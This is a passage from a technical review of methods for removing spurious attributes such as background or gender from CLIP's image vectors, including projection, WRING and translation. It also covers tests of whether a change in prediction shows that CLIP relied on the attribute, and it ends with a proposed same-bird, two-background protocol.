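| **ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B** | 14.5 points | 4.0 | 4.4 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

Both methods reduced the target imbalance by similar amounts, but projection disturbed the other attribute more. Its effect also varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points around the averages in the table. With text directions, projection changed the other attribute by less than 1% on average, but it hardly reduced the target imbalance.

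Removing race on CelebA had the largest effects. For words about behaviour, it changed ViT-L/14's gender imbalance by 20.5 points, while WRING changed it by 0.5 points. The imbalance was 17.7 points before the removal, so it could not have fallen by 20.5 and must have risen. The race labels here were predicted by CLIP, so the "race" directions could have included some information about gender.

Image directions are likely to overlap in general. If each direction is the average vector of a group's photos, the averages for men, women and every racial group all contain what face photos have in common. Removing the span of the gender averages also removes this shared part, which is also in the span of the race averages. So the two spans can't be perpendicular, even if the *differences* between genders are perpendicular to the differences between races.

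The side effects on actual labels were much smaller. After removing gender from the CelebA hair-colour task, Gerych and colleagues grouped the results by age, skin tone and nose shape. Worst-group accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.3 points with projection and by 0.7 to 1.8 points with WRING. For skin tone, WRING did slightly worse than projection.

On the fashion photos, both methods sometimes changed accuracy a lot. With ViT-B/32, projecting out gender with image directions raised accuracy for tops from 44% to 86% but lowered it for trousers and other bottoms from 26% to 11%. Using WRING with text directions to remove season instead lowered accuracy for tops to 14% and raised it for bottoms to 46%. In both cases, accuracy rose for one category and fell for the other, which suggests a general shift towards one category.

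### Rotating a query instead of shortening it

WRING (Weighted Rotational Debiasing) replaces the removed component with one of the same length that favours no group:

q′ = q − q_A + |q_A|u.

Here u is a unit vector in the removed subspace with the same cosine similarity to every group's vector. The new query is equally similar to the vectors for men and women, for example. Its length hasn't changed, so there is no enlarging factor, and its similarity to anything perpendicular to the removed subspace stays the same.

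With two groups, such as men and women, u points midway between their vectors. Suppose a query has a component of 0.30 along u and 0.04 along the difference between the groups. Projection removes both components, while WRING removes the 0.04 and changes the 0.30 to √(0.30² + 0.04²), or about 0.303.

In this case, WRING is almost the same as projecting out only the difference between the groups. Much of its advantage in the experiments could therefore come from keeping what photos of men and women have in common, rather than from the rotation. Comparing WRING with projection along the difference alone would settle this, but Gerych and colleagues compared it only with projections that removed the whole span. On the hair-colour task, WRING's worst-group accuracy was 80.6%, a lead over projection of probably only three photographs.

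### Subtracting the group's average component

For an image vector x with background a, the translation method of Lu and colleagues gives

x′ = x − λ_a v_a,

where v_a is the unit-length text vector for that background and λ_a is the average of v_a·x over photos that share it. Projection would subtract each photo's own component instead.

Suppose three photos with water backgrounds have components of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 along the water direction. Projection sets all three to zero. Translation subtracts their average, 0.20, which leaves −0.10, 0 and 0.10. If part of this variation comes from how clearly each photo shows a gull, only translation preserves it.

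Using the noisy-feature model mentioned earlier, Lu and colleagues prove that the best shift for each background moves the average background feature to zero. They also argue that projection works better only when the estimated direction is almost exactly right.

The earlier example with two noisy features, where w = (0.5, 0.8), supports this. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which was 38% before either method was applied.

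| Estimated background direction | Projection | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact** | 84% | 70% |
| **Bird component half the background component** | 67% | 69% |
| **(0.6, 0.8)** | 8% | 68% |

Projection does better than translation when the direction is exact, because it removes the noise in the background feature as well as the difference between backgrounds. With an inaccurate direction, projection removes so much of the bird feature that the classifier fails. Translation shifts the groups without changing the weights on either feature, so its accuracy barely changes. Lu and colleagues' published formula for projection has an error in its denominator, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.

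Translation can still shift the overall balance between the classes. Based on the prompt similarities from Chuang and colleagues, the dot product with w is 0.04 for water and −0.10 for land. If λ is 0.2 for both backgrounds, translation lowers margins on water by 0.008 and raises those on land by 0.020. This reduces the difference between backgrounds by 0.028, but it also raises the average margin by 0.006 if each background has the same number of photos.

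The averages must be computed carefully when the label and the background are correlated. The best λ would come from averages that weight waterbirds and landbirds equally, which requires class labels. Lu and colleagues use the plain average instead, after finding no significant difference between the two kinds of bird on the same background in Waterbirds. Estimating both the direction and the shift from the skewed training split would work much worse. It would subtract g + 0.84b from every photo on water, which moves a waterbird most of the way towards the landbirds.

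*Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports a similar failure on the chest X-rays. The researchers used each image's known tube status to subtract the overall difference between images with and without tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, tubes then became easier for a neural network to detect. The AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.94 with RAD-DINO and from 0.80 to 0.95 with BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP.

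Translation requires each photo's background label, and if CLIP predicts the wrong one, the photo's features move in the wrong direction. As an alternative, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to predict backgrounds from 100 to 1,000 labelled photos. Worst-group accuracy rose almost in proportion to the accuracy of those predictions, and with 1,000 labelled photos it nearly matched the result with every background known.

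## When does a changed prediction show that CLIP relied on the attribute?

A changed prediction is good evidence of reliance if the removed direction carried the attribute and little else, and if removing comparable but irrelevant directions doesn't have the same effect. The labels should also change as expected in each group. Even then, the result shows only that the last step of classification used the attribute. A background can also affect the label earlier, by changing how the encoder represents the bird, and detecting that usually requires editing the photograph.

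### Amnesic probing

The reasoning behind the test comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a study of language models. The paper divides a model into an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a classifier, which turns the vector into a prediction. If the classifier uses a property, removing that property from the vector should make its predictions worse. If removal has little effect, the property probably wasn't important to the prediction.

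"Amnesic Probing" used INLP to remove six linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words. When the input included the word to be predicted, BERT's accuracy was about 94%. Removing the part of speech lowered this to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing where phrases begin had almost no effect, although a probe could detect these boundaries with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

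In CLIP, the image encoder produces the vector and the class prompts supply the classifier. Unlike in BERT, removing a spurious attribute can raise accuracy as well as lower it, so a change in either direction is evidence that CLIP relied on the attribute.

*LEACE* notes that a model can be using an attribute only if its outputs contain information about that attribute. Researchers can check this on the balanced test split of Waterbirds without removing anything. If CLIP ignored the background, it should recognise waterbirds about equally often on water and on land, assuming backgrounds were assigned at random within each class. The *PRISM* results described earlier suggest a gap of about 21 points in favour of water, which is already strong evidence that the background affects the predicted labels. Removing a direction then tests whether the effect goes through that direction. CelebA doesn't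 allow the same inference, because the men and women in its photographs differ in many other ways.

### Changes with another cause

A predicted label can change because the removed direction also carried core features. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the classifier the true value of the removed property and retraining it. If the removal took only that property, accuracy should recover. For parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original level because the retraining itself helped. For grammatical roles (dependency labels), it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information.

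A simpler version of the check keeps the zero-shot classifier's weights, which retraining would replace. After removing the background direction, a researcher could add one constant to all margins on water and another to all margins on land to restore each background's original average margin. Nearly all the original predictions should return if the direction carried only the background's average effect, but many would stay changed if it also carried information about the birds. Differences between individual scenes could also keep some predictions from returning.

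A more direct check compares waterbirds with landbirds on the same background. If removing the direction sharply shrinks the difference between their average margins, the direction contained information about the bird. A newly trained probe can't replace this check, because it may use bird information that the fixed class prompts don't use.

Removal without centring can also change labels by shifting every margin. Dai and Joshi's tests on blond hair are an example. They trained a linear probe on CelebA and then removed one text vector from each face's features. The vector came from a prompt for the person's gender, a prompt for the opposite gender, or a meaningless string of letters and digits. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

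| Text vector removed | ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| **Meaningless string** | 61.7% | 50.6% |
| **Opposite gender** | 61.7% | 45.6% |
| **Matching gender** | 68.3% | 52.2% |

The meaningless string produced about two thirds as much gain as the matching prompt on the ViT, and almost nine tenths as much on the ResNet. If the worst group was the 180 blond men, as the percentages suggest, the matching prompt corrected a net 38 labels on the ViT and the meaningless string corrected a net 26. Without the meaningless string for comparison, all 38 corrections would have looked like evidence that CLIP relied on gender.

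This probably happens because the string's vector has much in common with the vectors of other texts, so removing it shifts the margins in a similar way. Average accuracy fell slightly in every case, as it would if the probe labelled more people "blond" overall. These results are for a trained probe, but the same could happen with zero-shot weights. An irrelevant prompt is therefore a useful control whenever a method removes whole prompt vectors.

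### Comparing with random directions

Removing enough directions will damage almost any classifier, whatever those directions encode. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) show how much the choice of method matters by repeating some of the BERT experiments with INLP, Mean Projection and LEACE. The table shows the results for dependency labels when BERT had to predict hidden words. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 57.0%, and its vectors had 768 dimensions.

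| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing dependency labels | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **INLP** | 738 | 17.0% | 9.2% |
| **Mean Projection** | 41 | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| **LEACE** | 41 | 48.2% | 56.5% |

With INLP, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the ones that encoded dependency labels, so the fall to 17.0% isn't evidence that BERT used those labels. The other two methods removed far fewer directions. With them, random removal had almost no effect, while removing the dependency labels lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points, which is much better evidence that BERT used them.

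Comparing INLP with its random control can also lead to different conclusions in different runs. For fine-grained parts of speech, with the words visible, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions, and accuracy fell to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% for random directions. In the rerun, INLP removed 765 directions, and accuracy fell to 14.6%, compared with 4.9% for random ones. Only the original result supported reliance on this property, because removing random directions in the rerun lowered accuracy more than INLP did.

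Most tests on CLIP remove ten directions or fewer, so this kind of general damage is less of a concern. But the random control is then too easy to beat, because a random subspace with k of the d dimensions contains, on average, only k/d of a vector's squared length. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) judge how strongly a language model's training loss responds to the directions that encode a concept. They measure the share of the loss gradient's squared length that lies in those directions, with k/d as the baseline.

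For a two-class zero-shot classifier, the gradient of the margin with respect to the image vector is w for every image, so the same measure gives a single direction v a share of (w·v)²/|w|². With the earlier rough estimate of 0.22 for w·v, and 0.5 for the length of w, the share is 19%. A random direction in 768 dimensions would average 0.13%.

Even a ratio that large would be weak evidence if v came from prompts. The vector w is also a difference between two text vectors, and text vectors probably vary mainly along a limited set of directions. Many differences between prompts would then overlap with w more than a random direction does, including ones unrelated to backgrounds. A more informative comparison would use directions from irrelevant pairs of prompts, such as "a photo taken in March" and "a photo taken in May".

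Image vectors also tend to vary less along random directions than along attribute directions, so removing a random direction changes them less. To match the variance, a researcher could take random weighted sums of the centred image vectors and keep those whose variance is close to that of the attribute direction.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, used a similar control on models that process both text and images. They removed the direction that separates text from images while the models answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy on written navigation problems fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on a logic task rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions matched this contrast. In a further test, they chose random directions that removed as much of the vectors' squared length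 as the real one. Removing the real direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 15.2 points more than on logic tasks, while removing the random ones produced no such gap on average.

The measured amount removed also depends on whether the average vector is subtracted first. In BAGEL, another of these models, one direction accounted for 47–58% of the vectors' squared length in the layers that mattered most. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average vector, that direction accounted for 0.4–3.2%. If an experiment on CLIP uses centred removal, its random directions should therefore match the variance around the mean rather than the total squared length.

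### Removing CLIP's ten most influential concepts

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, ran a random control on CLIP. They learned 4,751 directions in the vector space of a ResNet-50, one per concept, each starting from the text vector of a phrase such as "large wings". To get a class's score for an image, one multiplies the image's component along each direction by the class's component and adds up the products.

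Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the ten largest terms from the score for 5,000 images from a 100-class version of ImageNet. This changed 16.9% of the predicted labels, while subtracting ten random terms changed 1.4%. They conclude that CLIP causally uses these concepts.

The comparison favours the top ten terms by design, because the researchers selected the terms that contributed most to each image's score and then measured how far the score fell without them. Ten random terms out of 4,751 will usually contribute much less. The result confirms that removing large terms lowers the score more than removing small ones, but it can't show that CLIP relies on a particular attribute chosen in advance.

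Subtracting a concept's term does not remove the concept from the image vector. The learned directions overlap heavily, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75, so much of what one concept describes remains in the terms for others. The scores are also reconstructions, and their labels matched CLIP's for 92.9% of images. To test reliance on backgrounds, a researcher could choose the background concepts before looking at the scores, project them out of every image's vector, and compare the result with that of projecting out other concepts whose terms are equally large.

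### Reliance that the test can miss

If the removed direction was inaccurate, unchanged labels are only weak evidence that CLIP did not rely on the attribute. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with Chameleon-30B. They first estimated the direction between text and images without passing real images through the model, and removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 settings. When they used real images, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 with the first. Removing it hurt spatial tasks by 33.2 points more than logic tasks.

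The same could happen with a text-derived background direction in CLIP. A researcher can check by projecting out the direction and measuring how far apart the average vectors for new photographs with water and land backgrounds still are. If most of the original difference remains, unchanged labels are weak evidence that CLIP didn't rely on the background.

An attribute may also be spread over several directions, so that removing one leaves the rest. Removing more directions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the part of BAGEL that processes images for understanding, a probe could read spatial information from one direction with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction had no effect specific to spatial tasks. Removing 16 directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 on control tasks. These removals can't show whether the model doesn't use this spatial information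 or stores it together with information that every task needs.

An average can also hide reliance on an attribute. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. On Waterbirds, the aligned and conflicting groups can change in opposite directions and cancel out in the average, so researchers should report labels and margins for each group.

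### Erasing the background from the photograph

The alternative is to change the photograph and run the whole model again. Dai and Joshi used the outlines supplied with Waterbirds to erase everything except the bird, then repeated the zero-shot classification with the same prompts. Accuracy rose in both groups where the bird and background conflict, fell for waterbirds on water, and changed relatively little for landbirds on land.

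The results are good evidence that the background affected the labels, and they don't depend on finding the right direction. A general shift can't explain them, because it would have lowered accuracy in one of the conflicting groups. The birds being easier to see without clutter can't explain them either, because that should have helped waterbirds on water too.

Erasure also helped the trained probes more than projection did. Worst-group accuracy reached 91.1% on the ViT and 87.2% on the ResNet, compared with 88.2% and 79.3% after projecting out the exact background. If the probes for the erasure test were also trained on photos without backgrounds, some of this advantage came from the training.

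The choice of what replaces an erased background can greatly affect accuracy. Wu and Cai compared several options on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. They reported worst-group accuracy of 45.3% on unedited photos, 56.5% with only the bird visible, 33.9% with random noise behind it, and 64.3% with the bird painted onto another randomly generated noisy background. Accuracy reached 71.6% when they adjusted the background until, on its own, it was almost equally similar to both class prompts. Whether noise raised or lowered accuracy relative to the unedited photos depended on the type of noise.

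No single replacement background is clearly neutral. A blank or noisy background may look more like one class to CLIP, or make the photo so unusual that the bird becomes harder to recognise. Comparing the same bird on two real scenes avoids this problem because neither scene has to be neutral.

Wu and Cai also did the reverse by hiding the bird, which they found with a segmentation model, and measuring the margin of the background alone. For CelebA, they hid the hair and kept the face. In a random sample of 1,500 images from Waterbirds and CelebA, the margin of the remaining image was positively correlated with the margin of the full photo.

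This correlation is consistent with reliance on the background, but it could have other causes. In the Waterbirds training split, a classifier that used only the bird would also produce it, because most waterbirds are on water. Hiding the bird may also leave its outline visible. In face images, features that go with blond hair, such as pale eyebrows, could remain visible.

### Changing an attribute gradually

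Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, edit a photo in small steps and record the model's output after each one. Their score is the average size of the change in output per step. To check that the output follows the edit rather than varying at random, they shuffle the order of the steps 10,000 times and compare the shuffled scores with the original.

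Three classifiers were trained to tell cats from dogs, one on ordinary photos and two on photos in which fur colour was strongly correlated with the animal, with the correlation reversed between the two. An image-editing model then gradually darkened either the fur or the background of an example photo. All three classifiers responded significantly to both edits, but only the fur edit changed any predicted labels, and only for the two classifiers trained with the colour correlation.

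The classifier trained on ordinary photos scored 0.0099 for fur colour, nearly as high as the other two (0.0109 and 0.0110), but its label didn't change. A model's output can therefore depend on an attribute almost as much as a biased model's does without the attribute deciding the label for that photo. An experiment on CLIP should report changes in margins and labels separately.

Penzel and Denzler also tested CLIP's ViT-B/32 on photographs of toy animals on a turntable. The similarity to the correct class was highest when the toys were side-on and lowest when they faced towards or away from the camera. The test varied orientation, not background, but it shows that researchers can change one property of a real object without an editing model.

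Anyone can look at an edited photo and see whether something else changed, which isn't possible with a projected vector. This check matters because editing models sometimes alter more than the instruction specifies.

### Readout reliance and encoder reliance

Projection and image editing can disagree because they test different parts of the model. In *readout reliance*, the class prompts give weight to the part of the image vector that describes the background. In *encoder reliance*, the background changes the part that describes the bird, before CLIP compares the vector with the prompts. For example, the encoder might represent the same blurry white bird as more gull-like over the sea and more dove-like in a forest.

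Let δ be the vector of a bird on water minus the vector of the same bird on land. Changing the background from land to water changes the margin by

w·δ = (w·v)(v·δ) + w·(δ − (v·δ)v).

Projecting out v removes the first term and leaves the second. If v encodes only scenery, the second term includes any effect the background has through the bird features.

In the following example, one feature describes the bird and the other describes the background. Positive values mean "waterbird" and "water", respectively. The classifier uses only the bird feature, so w = (1, 0), but the value the encoder gives that feature also depends on the background.

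| Photo | Features | Original margin | After removing (0, 1) | After removing the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gull at sea** | (0.8, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| **Gull in a forest** | (−0.1, −1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.29 |
| **Sparrow at sea** | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.29 |
| **Sparrow in a forest** | (−0.8, −1) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.29 |

Moving either bird to the other background changes its label, so the model as a whole relies on the background. Removing the scenery direction, (0, 1), changes neither label, because the classifier gives that direction no weight. A researcher who ran only the removal test would miss the model's reliance on the background.

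The last column removes a different direction, (0.9, 2), which is the average difference between the same birds on water and on land. This direction includes the background's effect on the bird feature, and removing it corrects both wrong labels. So a projection can detect some of the encoder's reliance on the background if its direction comes from photographs of the same birds on both backgrounds. But the changed labels wouldn't show whether the prompts responded to scenery or the encoder had already altered the bird feature.

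Even this direction can miss an effect that differs between the classes. Suppose the forest makes every bird harder to see, so the gull's bird feature drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the sparrow's moves from −0.8 to −0.4. These changes cancel in the average, leaving only the scenery direction. Removing that direction changes no margins, although moving a bird to the forest halves its margin.

Mixing in a new background after encoding doesn't test the encoder either. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) combines the vectors of Waterbirds images with the vectors of scenes, which in one version come from a pool of 800 photographs. The encoder processes the bird and the new scene separately, so the combined vector can't show how the new scene would have changed the bird's features.

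Some evidence from language models suggests that the effect of removing a feature depends on the layer. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer had little effect, while removing it from the middle layers hurt these predictions most. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries to compute other features and no longer use them in the last layer.

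If an attribute is removed from an earlier layer, later layers may recover it from what remains. With the words visible, Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, and probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* addresses this with *concept scrubbing*, which repeats the erasure at every layer. Applying it to CLIP's image encoder could test whether the encoder relies on the attribute, with no need to edit photographs, but each extra erasure could also damage the bird features.

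### A proposed test with the same bird on two backgrounds

The following protocol is a proposal, not an established benchmark. It combines image editing with projection to separate the two kinds of reliance.

1. Cut out several hundred waterbirds and landbirds, and paste each one onto ten water scenes and ten land scenes, always at the same size and position. Use half of the birds and half of the scenes to estimate directions and the rest for testing.
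2. For each test bird, subtract its average margin on land from its average margin on water. This is the *swap effect*. Count how often the label differs between a water scene and a land scene, and compare this with how often it differs between two scenes of the same type.
3. Using the other half of the material, calculate a scene direction from photographs of empty water and land scenes. Also calculate a bird direction from the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same scenes.
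4. Remove the scene direction from the test vectors, with centring, and measure the swap effect again for each class.
5. Repeat the removal with random directions of equal variance and with a direction from an irrelevant difference, such as bright and dark water scenes. Check that waterbirds and landbirds on the same background remain as far apart as before.
6. Repeat everything with the species-name prompts suggested earlier.

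Two recent training methods show that the editing is practical. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pastes each subject onto ten random backgrounds and averages the resulting vectors to get a target that depends less on the scene. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses one mask to cut out the object and another to clear it from its original background, which limits how much background is copied with the object and how much of the object remains in the original scene. The protocol can avoid leaving traces of a bird in the background by using scenes that never contained one.

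The test compares each bird with itself, so it can detect small effects. If the swap effect has a standard deviation of 0.02 across 300 test birds, the standard error of its average is about 0.001. But the birds share a limited set of scenes, so the analysis should also check that the result holds when some scenes are left out.

The combination of results suggests an explanation:

| Effect of swapping the scene | Effect of removing the scene direction | Likely explanation |
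|---|---|---|
| **Margins change** | Most of the swap effect disappears | Readout reliance |
| **Margins change** | Most of it remains, and the leftover difference lies along the bird direction | Encoder reliance |
| **Margins change** | Most of it remains, and the leftover difference lies elsewhere | An inaccurate or incomplete scene direction |
| **Margins don't change** | Labels change anyway | A side effect of the removal |

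The first two rows aren't completely distinct. If CLIP gives an empty sea some of the features of a gull, the scene and bird directions overlap, and removing one also removes part of the other. Reporting the cosine similarity between them would show how much they overlap.

Faces are harder to test this way, because changing a person's apparent gender usually changes their hairstyle too. For the blond-hair task, a researcher could use a segmentation model to keep the hair pixels fixed while an editing model changes only the face.
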